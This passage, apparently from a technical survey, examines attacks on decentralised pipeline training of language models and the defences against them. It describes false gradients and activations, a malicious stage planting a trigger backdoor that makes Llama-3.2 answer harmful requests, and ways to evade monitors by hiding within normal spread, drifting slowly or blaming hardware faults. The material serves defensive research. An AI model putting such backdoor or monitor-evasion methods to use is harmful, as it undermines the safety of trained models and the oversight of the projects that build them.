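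Delayed gradients, the exception already mentioned, led to a loss of 10.157 despite their ordinary size. Reversing the current gradient sounds more harmful but led to a loss of only 3.893. Delayed gradients gave similar results on FineWeb (10.017) and OpenWebText (11.508), so this was not one unlucky run. It could still be a peculiarity of the implementation, which would appear on every dataset. Dolatabadi and colleagues don't explain it.

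On all three datasets, attackers that reversed the sign of their gradients did slightly less harm than attackers that sent zeros. This is surprising because, under simple averaging, a reversed gradient cancels an honest contribution as well as withholding the attacker's own. One possible reason is that several attackers shared a pipeline. If two of them reverse the gradient, the stages before both attackers receive the correct sign again, but no stage can recover a gradient that an attacker has replaced with zeros.

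Reversing every sign in an activation does similarly mild harm. It changes the activation far more than flipping 1% of the signs at random, which leaves the vector pointing almost exactly in its original direction, but it led to a lower loss (4.109) than the 1% flips did (4.670). The size of the change to an activation is therefore a poor guide to the damage. A full reversal is the same every time, so the other stages may be able to adjust to it, whereas random flips change different numbers in each message. This doesn't explain why flipping 30% of the signs did slightly less harm than flipping 1% on all three datasets.

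The forward attack ruined most of the fine-tuned models but only slowed pre-training. Averaging across replicas is an obvious possible explanation, since Lu and colleagues used a single pipeline. But the two studies also differ in model, optimiser settings, learning rate and starting point, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

### How much training does a slowdown cost?

A rise in loss from 3.821 to 3.942 is small but matters, because late improvements in loss take a lot of training. Dolatabadi and colleagues trained the same model for 30,000 steps in a longer clean run on C4 and reached a loss of 3.347. Six times as much training lowered the loss by 0.47, or about 0.18 for each doubling.

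At that rate, the model attacked with zero gradients ended where a clean model would have been after about 3,200 steps instead of 5,000. The equivalent was about 3,800 steps for the model with reversed gradients and about 2,600 for the worst of the models with random sign flips in the gradients. These estimates are rough and probably somewhat pessimistic, because loss usually falls faster early in training. Still, an attack that barely shows in the loss curve could waste between a quarter and half of the project's computing budget.

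For random sign flips in activations, the same calculation gives only 200 to 300 steps, fewer than the 1,000 clean steps these models had before the first attack. The estimate is too crude to trust this far from the two measured points, but these models may have made no progress after the attacks began.

Free-riding on activations is therefore a serious threat even if nobody intends sabotage. The obvious shortcuts are to send zeros, random numbers or an old result. Training collapsed when any of these were sent as activations, and only zeros had a mild effect when sent as gradients.

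### The limits of 5,000 steps

Each step processed 96 sequences of 1,024 tokens, so the 5,000-step runs covered about 490 million tokens. That is less than one token per parameter, while a common rule of thumb for efficient training is about 20. The clean model was still improving quickly when the experiment ended.

The final losses therefore don't show whether an attacked model would catch up with more training or remain permanently worse. A delay costs money, but the convergence theorem in the previous section suggests that a steady bias in the gradients may leave a gap that further training cannot close. Finding out which happens would require training attacked and clean models until both stop improving. The runs also don't show how quickly a collapsed model would recover after the attackers leave, or whether it would be cheaper to return to a copy saved before the attack.

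The final loss also depends partly on when the attacks started, which a real attacker would choose for itself. The learning rate fell steadily after step 1,000, reaching zero at step 5,000, so late attackers could move the weights much less than early ones. At least one group of attackers started only at step 4,411, when the rate was about 15% of its peak.

Dolatabadi and colleagues ran most settings with a single random seed, which determines the initial weights and the choice of malicious workers. They repeated two attacks with five seeds, but only with their defence switched on. For the collapsed models this hardly matters, since the increases in loss are so large. For the slowdowns, the other datasets serve as a partial substitute:

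| False gradients | Increase in loss on C4 | FineWeb | OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.121 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Sign reversed | 0.072 | 0.061 | 0.082 |
| 1% of signs flipped | 0.161 | 0.159 | 0.179 |
| 30% of signs flipped | 0.112 | 0.126 | 0.128 |

The increases are consistent enough that chance is unlikely to explain the slowdown. But differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between attacks mean little, because two FineWeb runs without attackers, one with monitoring and one without, ended 0.022 apart.

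In these experiments, Dolatabadi and colleagues simulated the grid on a few servers with eight graphics cards each. They also tested the SWARM system, again with the 0.6-billion-parameter model, using 128 workers on separate cloud machines in different locations. Three of the eight workers at each attacked stage were malicious, about 15% of the attackers were active at a time, and they used a mixture of methods. With random routing through 13 exposed stages, roughly half of all microbatches would have passed through an active attacker. Without a defence, the attacks severely disrupted training, so the vulnerability does not depend on the fixed grid. For the larger models, with 1.2 and 4 billion parameters, they report attacked runs only with the defence in place.

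## Can a malicious stage change the model without slowing its training?

The attacks in the previous section slowed or ruined training, and the damage was eventually visible in the loss. Ersoy and colleagues tried to do harm that could not be detected this way. In their experiment, one middle stage planted a backdoor during fine-tuning, and the finished model usually answered harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger word.

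Lu and colleagues warned of attacks like this in a 2023 preprint. They cited earlier research in which attackers implanted backdoors without seeing the original training data, and argued that the same could happen in decentralised training.

The attacker in the 2026 study alters the weights of its own stage, using a change it worked out beforehand on a copy of the public starting model. It then computes correctly with the altered weights, so the activations and gradients it sends are what its layers really produce, although honest training would have given those layers different weights.

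### Why ordinary text leaves the backdoor alone

To see how a change like this can stay hidden, suppose stage 2 receives a number a, which carries the ordinary content of the text, and a number t, which is 1 if the trigger word is present and 0 otherwise. The stage computes h₂ = θ₂a + φt. In an honest stage φ is 0, and the attacker sets it to 5.

On text without the trigger, t is 0, so h₂, the loss and all the gradients are the same as before. The weight gradient for φ is g₃t, which is 0, so training on such text never corrects φ. When the trigger appears, h₂ shifts by 5, and the honest stages 3 and 4 work with the shifted value.

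In real networks, the trigger and ordinary text are not so separate. A change to the weights has some effect on ordinary text, and training on ordinary text can partly undo the change. Stage 2 never receives the text, but its input must carry information about which words occurred because the later stages need this to make their predictions, so the trigger still reaches stage 2 in some form.

### The experiment

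Ersoy and colleagues used Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The run was meant to fine-tune the model on financial text, and the attacker controlled the second of the four stages. After training, the researchers gave the model harmful prompts with and without the trigger word, and used Llama Guard 3, a model trained to recognise unsafe text, to judge the answers.

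The trigger cut the share of safe answers from 80% to 6%. The validation loss on the financial task stayed close to that of a run without an attacker. *Backdoor in the Middle*, an account by Gensyn, whose researchers led the study, describes a huge spike in validation loss at the start of training with a cruder version of the attack, so watching the loss is useful against a clumsy attacker.

Without the trigger, about 20% of the model's answers were unsafe, the same share as after fine-tuning without an attacker. Gensyn describes this as a side effect of the post-training. The trigger thus raised the unsafe share by about 74 percentage points, somewhat less than the reported success rate of 94% suggests. The side effect helps the attacker, because a project that tested its finished model on harmful prompts without the trigger would get about the same result as after a clean run.

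A careful project would probably respond to that 20% with more safety training. When Ersoy and colleagues tried this on the backdoored model, the trigger still produced unsafe answers to about 60% of the prompts, although the same training removed the backdoor left by the cruder attack. The example with φ suggests that the backdoor survived because safety training on prompts without the trigger does little to change the weights that respond to it.

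However, the safety training was fairly light. It ran for 500 steps at a tenth of the fine-tuning learning rate. Adam's steps are roughly proportional to the learning rate, so the safety training could move each weight only about a tenth as far as the fine-tuning could. More safety training might have removed more of the backdoor. Backdoors planted through poisoned instruction data can also persist. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes some that remained highly active after further fine-tuning on other datasets.

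The fall from 80% to 6% is too large for judge errors to explain, but it was measured on one model with a billion parameters and one fine-tuning dataset. Ersoy and colleagues describe the attack as independent of the domain or dataset. That is true of its design, because the attacker prepares the change without seeing the project's data, but showing that the attack works equally well on other data would require more runs.

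The attacker also knew the starting model and the exact boundaries of its stage. In a much longer run, the other stages would move further from their starting weights, and a change prepared for the original model might no longer work with them. In pre-training from random weights, the attacker would have no trained model on which to prepare the change. The study doesn't test either case, and the only defence it tests is the later safety training.

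### What a normal loss can hide

The validation text will rarely contain a trigger that the attacker chose. Even if it does, the average loss will barely change. If one validation example in a thousand contains the trigger, and the backdoor raises the loss on that example by 5, a very large increase, the average rises by only 0.005. This is less than a quarter of the difference between the two attacker-free FineWeb runs in the previous section.

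A project could instead search for the trigger. This might succeed, so *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) goes slightly too far when it argues that clients of a dishonest fine-tuning company cannot detect a backdoor while its trigger is unknown. Trying each of Llama 3's 128,256 tokens with 100 harmful prompts would take about 13 million answers, which is feasible for a small model. But there are more than 16 billion ordered pairs of tokens, and a trigger can be longer than two tokens.

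Gensyn concludes that "learning based verification systems may not provide any security", apparently meaning checks that judge participants by the results of training. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that validation loss and performance on the intended task can look normal while a backdoor is present. It provides little evidence about checks that examine the weights or the messages.

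### Altered weights and altered messages

False messages mainly damage other participants' weights, but an altered stage is itself part of the finished model. When the project joins the four stages, the resulting model contains the second stage's backdoor, even if the honest stages have learned nothing harmful.

Replacing the attacker's stage with an honest copy would probably remove most of the backdoor, because the other stages never trained on text with the trigger. Nobody has tested this, and a project with a single pipeline may have no honest copy of that stage except its starting weights.

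Recomputing a stage's messages might not reveal that its weights were altered. If the checker uses the same altered weights, it gets the same numbers and the messages pass. This is an inference from how such checks work, not an experimental result. In the defence of Lu and colleagues, a neighbouring stage holds a duplicate of the layers it checks, and the two copies are supposed to stay identical throughout training. If the duplicate takes its weights from the stage itself, it receives the backdoor too. If the neighbour instead starts from the public weights and calculates every update independently, the copies differ as soon as the attacker alters the stage's weights, and the check can detect the change.

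*Verde* (2025) describes a system that also covers the updates. Participants commit to saved checkpoints by publishing their hashes (short digital fingerprints), and the system settles disputes by re-running short segments of training from those checkpoints. At least two participants must run the whole program, so the total computation at least doubles.

Statistical monitoring is harder to judge. Dolatabadi and colleagues list backdoors among the threats to decentralised training but focus on disruption. Their system compares each message with a running average of earlier ones, so it could detect altered weights if they changed the messages enough. They may have done so in the backdoor experiment even though the loss stayed steady, since activations can change considerably without affecting the predictions. The system also treats a deviation as natural drift if more than half of a stage's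 workers show it. Taken literally, that rule would class any deviation as drift when a stage has only one worker, as the attacker's stage did in this experiment.

Honest replicas of the same stage would make the attack harder. If replicas average only their weight gradients, a change that one makes to its own weights does not automatically reach the others. The finished model would contain the backdoor if the project took its copy of the stage from the attacker, or if the attacker spread the change through the averaged gradients, though robust aggregation might limit the second route. In SWARM, newcomers download their weights from existing members of the pool, so altered weights could also spread that way.

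Replicas should have the same weights, so a project could compare those weights directly. An attacker might submit a clean copy for the comparison while computing with the altered one, but recomputing the attacker's messages from the clean copy would expose the mismatch. Ersoy and colleagues did not test any of this.

### Steering another party through gradients

A malicious stage can plant a backdoor in its own layers by altering its weights. Researchers have studied whether an attacker can also plant one in another party's layers through the messages it sends. They studied this in split learning, where two parties share a model. A client keeps its data private and runs the first layers, and a server runs the rest. They exchange activations and activation gradients, as two pipeline stages do. In the basic version, the server also has the labels and computes the loss, which gives it more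 power than a middle stage has.

A malicious server can steer the client's training. In *Unleashing the Tiger*, Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020) had the server abandon the agreed task and train its own network, whose outputs it could convert back into the inputs. The server then sent the client gradients that made the client's outputs resemble that network's, which let the server reconstruct the client's private data. The attack needed public data similar to the client's but no knowledge of the client's layers.

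The aim of that attack was theft, and a server that abandons the real task leaves traces. *SplitGuard* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2021) lets a client detect that a server is steering it, and *SplitOut* (2023) proposes outlier detection for the same purpose.

Planting a backdoor through gradients is harder. Tajalli, Ersoy and Picek (2023), in *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning*, tried two methods on three small image-recognition networks. They made the attacker's task easy by using a trigger that covered an 8 × 8 square in images no larger than 32 × 32 pixels. On MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, the better method succeeded up to 100% of the time. On pictures of clothing and on CIFAR10, which contains small colour photographs, its best runs reached almost 79%, but most runs failed. The other method failed in almost all cases.

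Tajalli and colleagues explain the failures with the formula for weight gradients, which is a product of two factors. The server controls one, the activation gradient, but the other depends on the client's own input, and an honest client never processes an image with the trigger. In the example above, if φ belonged to an honest client, t would be 0, so its gradient g·t would be 0 whatever value of g the server sent.

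They suspect that MNIST was an exception because its images are so simple that the client's few layers passed the trigger on to the server, where the backdoor was. Further tests fit this explanation. The attack worked about as well on handwritten letters, but still failed on clothing even after they reduced the categories to five. If they are right, the attack succeeded mainly because the server had changed its own weights, as the attacker did in the 2026 study. Language models may be more exposed than image classifiers in this respect, since their early layers have to pass on information about individual words.

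The argument about gradients doesn't apply to the stages after an attacker, because false activations change their inputs. *ProtoGuard-SL* (2026) notes that backdoor attacks on split learning typically come from clients, which poison their data or manipulate the activations they send to the server. The negative result for servers may not be final, since *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) describes a later attack in which the server implants a backdoor by manipulating gradients, without access to the client's raw data.

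The closest precedent for the pipeline attack is *Dullahan* (2024), in which the server puts the backdoor directly into its own part of the network. Because clients might inspect the gradients they receive, the attack was designed to manipulate them as little as possible, or not at all.

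## Why is tampering hard to detect?

How much an inspector can learn from a message depends on what there is to compare it with, so data-parallel training is much easier to defend than pipeline-parallel training.

Data-parallel workers all estimate the same weight gradient, but from different text, so estimates from honest workers vary around a common value. Suppose five workers report 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 10 for one weight. The mean is 2.8, so one dishonest worker nearly triples the update. The median is 1.0, and it stays there however large the fifth value is.

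Krum, a rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, applies a similar idea to whole gradients. For n workers, of which at most f are malicious, Krum scores each gradient by summing its squared distances to the n − f − 2 gradients nearest to it. It uses the gradient with the lowest score and discards the others. In the example, with f = 1, each worker that reported 1.0 scores 0.01 and the worker that reported 10 scores about 160. Krum's guarantee requires n ≥ 2f + 3, so in a group of eight replicas it holds for at most two malicious workers.

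An attacker can concentrate its error in a few weights, which barely changes the distance between gradients with millions of entries. Bulyan (2018) counters this by running a rule such as Krum repeatedly to select a set of gradients. For each weight, it then averages the selected values closest to the median. Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 workers to tolerate f malicious ones, so a group of eight can tolerate only one.

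Centred clipping keeps every gradient but limits its influence. Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2022), who use it in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, define the result as the vector x that solves

Σᵢ (gᵢ − x) · min(1, τ/‖gᵢ − x‖) = 0.

Each gradient gᵢ pulls x towards itself with a force that grows with distance, up to a maximum of τ. With τ = 1, the five values above give x = 1.25 whether the last worker sends 10 or a million. The rule behaves like the mean when τ is large and like a median when τ is small.

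### Hiding in the normal spread

Robust aggregation rules work best when a false gradient stands out. "A Little Is Enough" (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack whose false gradients are hard to tell from honest ones. The attackers estimate the mean and spread of the honest values, then all send the same value slightly to one side of the mean.

Suppose six honest workers report 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, and three attackers all report 0.8. The honest mean is 1.0. Including the attackers lowers the mean to 0.93 and gives a median of 0.90. Krum selects 0.8, because the three identical values are each other's nearest neighbours. The two robust rules, the median and Krum, are therefore further from the honest mean than plain averaging. The low value that looks most suspicious, 0.7, came from an honest worker.

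The error at each step is small, but the attackers can choose the same direction every time, and training does not average out errors that all point the same way. Gorbunov and colleagues also found that stronger clipping, which brings their rule closer to a median, made the rule more sensitive to this attack.

### Random checks in a project open to anyone

They therefore added checks that do not depend on how a gradient looks. Their system has no trusted server, and every peer holds the whole model. The training data are public, and a shared random number determines which examples each peer processes. Any peer can therefore reproduce any other peer's gradient. A training step works as follows:

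1. Each peer computes its gradient, splits it into parts and publishes a hash of each part. After that it cannot change the gradient unnoticed.
2. Each peer collects one part from everybody, combines the copies by centred clipping and returns the result.
3. The peers jointly draw a new random number, which fixes a random direction. Each publishes how far its clipped difference from the combined result points in that direction. These numbers must add up to zero if the result solves the equation above, so the peers can catch a false result without exchanging all the gradients again.
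4. The random number also selects some peers as validators and assigns each of them another peer to check. A validator recomputes that peer's gradient instead of computing its own for the next step.
5. If a validator reports a mismatch, everybody else repeats the calculation. They ban the accused peer if the accusation is correct and the validator if it is false.

Some misconduct, such as failing to send data on time, leaves no proof. Any peer can have another removed for this, but must leave as well. Each pair removed includes at least one malicious peer, so a malicious minority cannot become a majority this way.

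Gorbunov and colleagues tested the system on an image classifier with 16 peers, 7 of them malicious. The honest peers usually banned all seven within 150 steps of the first attack. One validator per step was enough against every attack except "A Little Is Enough", which required two validators, using an eighth of the computing power. Most of the other defences they tried failed against most attacks. Training with a separate median for each weight did not converge even without attackers.

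With one validator per step, an honest validator would at first check each attacker about once every 27 steps. An attacker that tampered in only one step out of ten would last about ten times as long but complete the same number of tampered steps before being caught. This fits the finding that periodic attacks made no significant difference.

### No second opinion between stages

These defences protect weight gradients but mostly fail for the messages between stages. Lu and colleagues point out that a stage in a single pipeline has nothing to compare a message with. They give the example of a stage that receives a vector of zeros and has to rely on the stage before it. A simple filter could reject zeros, but they also note that real tampering would be much less obvious.

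Replicas help less than one might expect because they process different texts, so their activations differ even without tampering. If one pipeline processes a recipe and another a football report, the average of their activations represents neither text, and the next stage could not use it to predict the next word of either. Weight gradients can be averaged because all the texts share one weight update. Activation gradients, like activations, are specific to a text, since they indicate how the output for that text should change. Lu and colleagues add that activations vary more with the data than gradients do, which makes defences based on averages less accurate.

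Random validators are also harder to use when each peer runs only part of the model. A validator can check a peer that runs the whole model with public data alone, but to check stage 9 it also needs the activation that stage 9 received. It must either run the eight earlier stages or trust somebody's record of that activation. Dolatabadi and colleagues also object that some attacks do their damage within a few steps, before a random check is likely to catch them.

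A monitor can still compare summaries that depend less on the text. To find hardware faults, Xia and colleagues measure how much each layer increases the typical size of the numbers passing through it, then compare each worker with the median of the other replicas. But an attacker can alter a message without changing the typical size of its numbers. Dolatabadi and colleagues compared each message with the average from a single step. This caught every attacker, but it also flagged more than three honest workers for each one, and the final loss was 6.248, compared with about 3.8 in a clean run.

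Robust aggregation of weight gradients might offer some protection even against false activations. If an attacker corrupts one pipeline in eight, that pipeline produces unusual weight gradients at many stages, and a median or Krum could discount them. But this requires a majority of clean pipelines, which is a stronger condition than an honest majority at each stage. Four attackers, each in a different pipeline and at a different stage, can corrupt half of the eight pipelines while every stage still has at least seven honest workers.

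Dolatabadi and colleagues combined each of two aggregation rules, Krum and Bulyan, with their monitoring in a test on FineWeb with mixed attacks. The final losses were 3.873 and 3.883, slightly worse than the 3.827 from plain averaging with the same monitoring. They conclude that the two kinds of defence are compatible, but the test doesn't show how well the aggregation rules would work alone.

Pipelines also need more checks. A data-parallel worker submits one gradient per step, while each microbatch in a 16-stage pipeline involves 30 messages between stages. Lu and colleagues note that an attacker could tamper with any of these messages, and checking them all slows down every exchange.

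### Honest stages that look guilty

Even a reliable test for abnormal messages might not identify the attacker. If a worker at stage 2 of a 16-stage pipeline sends a false activation, the honest workers at stages 3 to 15 may all send abnormal activations too. Dolatabadi and colleagues call this the cascading effect. It also occurs in the backward pass, where a false gradient from stage 14 can make the workers at stages 13 to 2 look malicious.

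Blaming the first stage with an abnormal output works against crude attacks, but a more careful attacker can exploit the fact that later stages may enlarge an error. Suppose the monitor flags deviations above 10%, each stage enlarges an error by a factor of 1.3, and the attacker at stage 2 introduces an error of 6%. The deviation is 7.8% after stage 3 and 10.1% after stage 4, so the monitor flags stage 4. If the project replaces that worker, the monitor will soon flag the replacement too.

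The monitoring system of Dolatabadi and colleagues, SENTINEL, inspects messages on trusted machines between the stages. These machines, called verifiers, warn one another about suspected corruption to avoid blaming honest workers, but the warning has to start at the right stage.

Random routing could make an attacker easier to identify. In a fixed pipeline, the attacker and its neighbours handle the same microbatches, so their records look alike. In SWARM, the attacker's neighbours can change with each microbatch. If each stage has eight equally fast workers and only one attacker is active, the attacker handles every corrupted microbatch, while an honest worker at another stage handles only about one in eight of them. A project that logs the routes could look for this pattern, but several simultaneous attackers would make it less clear, and the corrupted updates would already have changed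 the model.

### What the loss says about the culprit

The loss is even less specific as evidence of tampering, because it is a single number that depends on every stage. If one pipeline's loss is suddenly high, the cause could be a false activation from any of its exposed workers, a hardware fault or an unusually difficult text.

A false activation gradient is even harder to trace. As in the scalar example, it leaves the current loss unchanged, and the damage appears only after the update. By then, the replicas have averaged their weight gradients, so the loss rises in all pipelines and does not even show which one contained the attacker.

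A project could exclude workers one at a time and see whether the loss recovers. This would be slow with 128 workers, and would fail if several attackers were active or the weights took a long time to recover.

Some harmful errors also change the loss very little. Xia and colleagues explain why this happens with errors in a layer's queries and keys. The layer turns the queries and keys into attention weights that always add up to one, then adds the result to its input, and both steps make the error less visible. A monitor of activation sizes can also miss it. But the model has drawn on the wrong words, and this affects the next update.

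### Normal change during training

Honest activations change as the weights do, so a reference taken early in training becomes outdated. Xia and colleagues found that even on hardware they trusted, the normal differences between workers varied with the data and the progress of training, so they calibrated their monitor on a sliding window of recent steps.

An attacker can exploit an adjustable reference by changing its messages slowly, because the monitor uses those messages to update what counts as normal. Honest replicas limit how far the reference can shift. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that errors of size ε can shift their running average by at most ε times the malicious share of the replicas, which is a quarter of the error for two attackers among eight replicas. In a single pipeline, the malicious stage supplies all the data for its own reference, so the reference can move as far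 as its messages do.

A sudden change that affects many workers is also ambiguous, since it may come from the data, the model or a coordinated attack. The majority rule in SENTINEL would class an attack by more than half of a stage's workers as natural drift. In asynchronous training, where workers do not all update at the same time, honest replicas may also shift naturally at different times. Dolatabadi and colleagues leave that case to future work.

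### Rounding and compression

Two honest machines can get different results from the same calculation. Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions matters. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 256 is 258. Adding 1 to 256 gives 256, and adding another 1 still gives 256, but adding the two ones first gives 258. Graphics cards usually add in higher precision, which makes the differences smaller, but different models of card may still divide up and order the same sum differently.

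A large training run contains so many additions that even fault-free repeats of it give different results. Xia and colleagues repeated clean runs of a model with 135 million parameters and found that the loss at the same step differed by up to 0.009. Ma and colleagues needed a compiler that fixed the order of all instructions before they could attribute every mismatch to a hardware fault. An open project that uses many types of consumer GPU does not get this consistency automatically, though software for reproducible arithmetic can provide it.

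Without such software, a check has to allow small differences. Rounding a number to bfloat16 can change it by up to about 0.4%. If the check allows differences that large, an attacker can shift every number by 0.4% in any direction they choose, whereas ordinary rounding errors partly cancel out.

Compression forces a checker to tolerate larger differences between the message it receives and its own result. Projects with slow connections may send each number as one of 256 levels. If the levels cover the range from −10 to 10, they are about 0.08 apart, and rounding to the nearest one changes a number by up to 0.04. A checker that applies the same compression can compare the compressed versions instead, but a tiny difference between two graphics cards' results can then push a number across the boundary between two levels and become a difference of 0.08. Some methods also round up or down at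 random, so even the same machine can produce different messages from the same numbers, and the checker can't reproduce a message reliably unless it knows the random choices.

### Faulty chips

Defective hardware can make an honest participant look malicious, and a malicious participant can blame its tampering on defective hardware. Ma and colleagues tested fifteen defective machines and found that their faults varied enormously. On one machine, almost 3% of the numbers in the attention outputs were wrong. On another, the forward pass had no errors, and fewer than one number in 100 trillion was wrong in one part of the backward pass.

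The errors were also irregular. Two machines made errors only in occasional bursts, and two others made the most errors in the first few steps. Some of the machines had passed their initial tests and started to fail only after use in training. A participant could therefore have a good record for months and then send false results without knowing it.

The largest error in the weight gradients on any machine was 5.1% of the size of the correct gradient, and on twelve of the fifteen machines it stayed below 2%. Many of the attacks described earlier change a message far more than this, so an attacker who sent zeros or reversed every sign would struggle to blame a hardware fault. They could more plausibly blame one for a small, occasional error, especially since Altenbernd and colleagues note that faults can behave like harmless numerical noise.

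Hardware faults that silently corrupt data are rare per chip, at least in data centres. Ma and colleagues cite Meta's report that silent data corruption interrupted a training run on about 16,000 graphics cards six times in 54 days. At that rate, 128 cards would have one such interruption about every three years. The true fault rate must be higher, because not every fault interrupts training, and home computers do not go through a cloud provider's stress tests. Still, a small project that sees several apparent hardware faults a week has reason to suspect another cause, such as tampering.

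Methods for repairing silent data corruption are of limited use against attackers. Altenbernd and colleagues repeat the latest training step when an update looks harmful, and Xia and colleagues calculate queries and keys twice and compare fingerprints. A temporary fault is unlikely to produce the same wrong result twice, but an attacker can send the same false result again. The second calculation therefore has to run on a machine the attacker does not control.

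### Newcomers and occasional attackers

A monitor uses a worker's past messages to establish what is normal for that worker, and a newcomer has none. A banned attacker can also return under a new name, or one person can pose as many participants (a Sybil attack). Gorbunov and colleagues propose that newcomers prove they have computed gradients honestly over many consecutive steps before their contributions count. This ties an attacker's influence to its computing power and requires substantial computation for each new identity, but an attacker can behave well during the trial and tamper afterwards.

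A stage can lose its honest majority when workers disconnect. If two honest workers leave a stage with five honest and three malicious workers, half of the remaining six are malicious. Honest workers with unstable connections can also miss an update and keep computing with old weights, so their messages look wrong even though their calculations are correct.

Because honest participants also produce these irregularities, a monitor has to tolerate occasional anomalies. An attacker that knows the monitor's rule can tamper as often as the rule allows. That limit reduces the harm of an untargeted attack, since the fault experiments showed that a model can recover from rare errors. It offers less protection when the attacker makes a lasting change, for example to its own weights.

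### How many false alarms can a project afford?

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms. If a monitor checks 128 honest workers once per step and wrongly flags 1% of honest messages, it flags 1.28 honest workers per step on average. If the errors are independent, 72% of steps have at least one false alarm. Over 4,000 steps, the monitor raises about 5,100 false alarms, or 40 for each worker.

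If one of the 128 workers tampers at every step and the monitor always catches it, only about 44% of the flags are correct, because the monitor also flags an average of 1.27 honest workers per step. If the attacker instead tampers once in 100 steps, there is about one correct flag for every 128 false ones. A project that banned workers at their first flag would lose nearly all its honest workers within a few hundred steps.

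These figures assume a single test per worker. Dolatabadi and colleagues apply four measures of deviation to both activations and activation gradients, which gives eight tests. They set each threshold to keep the false alarm rate below a chosen level, such as 1%. If the eight tests were independent and each had a false alarm rate of exactly 1%, the monitor would flag an honest worker in almost 8% of steps. The actual share should be lower, because an unusual text is likely to trigger several tests at once.

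Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but lets attackers tamper more without being detected. To expect only one false alarm in 4,000 steps, with 128 workers each tested once per step, the project needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.0002% per test. If honest deviations follow a normal distribution, the threshold has to rise from 2.6 standard deviations to 4.8, so an attacker's messages can deviate almost twice as far without triggering an alarm.

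The project could instead ban a worker only after five flags in a row, which would take five steps for an attacker that the monitor catches every time. If false alarms were independent and occurred 1% of the time, the chance of an honest worker getting five in a row, starting at a given step, would be one in ten billion. But the main causes of false alarms are not independent from step to step. A defective chip can produce errors repeatedly, and an honest worker that comes after an attacker in a fixed pipeline receives corrupted input at every step, so it can collect five flags as quickly as the attacker does.

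## Can repeating the computation catch tampering, and at what cost?

A stage has only one correct output for a given input and weights, apart from rounding. Another machine with the same weights can therefore check a message by repeating the calculation, without having to define what a normal message looks like. But the checker needs the sender's true input and has to redo the sender's work.

### Letting the next stage check

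Lu and colleagues built a defence on this idea, inspired partly by Bamboo, a system that keeps backup computing resources ready for hardware failures. Each stage holds its own layers and a copy of the previous stage's layers. Suppose stage 3 in a pipeline of six is malicious:

1. Stage 3 receives h₂ from stage 2 and should compute h₃ = f₃(h₂). It has to send stage 4 both its input and its output.
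2. Stage 4 runs its copy of stage 3's layers on the reported input and compares the result with the reported output. If stage 3 sent −h₃, the two differ.
3. Stage 3 could instead invent an input x and send x together with f₃(x), which would pass that comparison. To prevent this, stage 2 also sends h₂ directly to stage 4, which checks that stage 3 reported the same input.
4. If either check fails, stage 4 alerts the project before it starts its own calculation.

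An alert can have three causes: stage 3 tampered, stage 4 raised a false alarm, or stage 2 sent different activations to stages 3 and 4. Lu and colleagues rule out the last by routing all messages through a trusted central server. Stage 2 submits h₂ once, and the server passes the same copy to stages 3 and 4, so only those two remain under suspicion.

The server then skips both suspects and sends h₂ to stage 5. This is tolerable to some extent because a transformer has residual connections, and h₂ has the same format as stage 5's usual input. Stage 2 must leave its weights unchanged in this iteration, because stage 3 holds the copy of them and was skipped. One detected attack therefore makes stages 2, 3 and 4, half of a six-stage pipeline, miss an update.

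A malicious stage 4 could exploit this rule by raising a false alarm in every iteration. The server would then keep skipping both stage 4 and the honest stage 3, and stage 2 would never learn anything either. The attacker doesn't have to send any false activations. The server cannot tell whether the alarm is false or stage 3 is tampering unless it repeats stage 3's calculation itself or asks somebody else who has the weights to do so.

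### Does the scheme catch everything?

Lu and colleagues claim a detection rate of 100%. They derive this from the logic of the checks, assuming that the attacker controls only one stage, and did not test detection separately. If stages 3 and 4 cooperate, stage 3 can send a false activation and stage 4 can compute correctly with it without raising an alert. Stage 5 finds nothing wrong, because stage 4's output is correct for the input it received.

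The argument also assumes that two honest machines will get the same result. The experiments used four types of graphics card, which may round differently, but the check as described tests only whether the results match.

For the backward pass, Lu and colleagues say only that the procedure is the same in the opposite direction. Taken literally, this would require stage 3 to hold a copy of stage 4's layers to check the gradient it receives, so the middle stages would each hold three sets of layers. Stage 5 already has a copy of stage 4's layers, so letting it check that gradient instead might avoid the third set. The published tests of the defence cover only the forward attack.

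### Why the defended models beat the clean ones

In these tests, the attacker reversed the sign of activations in half of the iterations, a rate that Lu and colleagues state in the preprint. The final perplexities were:

| Model and text | No attack | Attack without defence | Attack with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M, arXiv | 22.61 | 601.92 | 19.31 |
| OPT-350M, OpenWebText | 41.38 | 3,563.56 | 34.85 |
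| Bloom-560M, arXiv | 67.15 | 1,682.94 | 22.54 |
| Bloom-560M, OpenWebText | 122.25 | 3,984.84 | 61.65 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, arXiv | 35.34 | 185.11 | 19.12 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, OpenWebText | 53.41 | 2,435.17 | 36.56 |
| Bloom-7B, arXiv | 59.06 | 818.43 | 27.91 |
| Bloom-7B, OpenWebText | 102.94 | 3,077.24 | 52.62 |

The defence prevented the collapse in all eight cases. The defended models had perplexities 15% to 66% lower than the unattacked, overfitted models.

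Skipping stages probably acted as regularisation, which reduces overfitting. Lu and colleagues modelled it on stochastic depth, an established regularisation technique that skips random layers during training, and they suspect it had the same effect here. The skipped stages also received fewer updates, which by itself would slow memorisation.

Some overfitting seems to have remained. On arXiv abstracts, the defended Bloom-7B had a worse perplexity than the defended Bloom-560M (27.91 against 22.54), although the larger model should normally predict better. The two perplexities are comparable because both models divide text into the same tokens.

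These results therefore can't show how much quality a project loses by skipping stages. A fairer test would compare the defended model with a clean one that also used stochastic depth. In a long pre-training run, the model sees little text twice and rarely overfits, so the missed updates might only slow learning.

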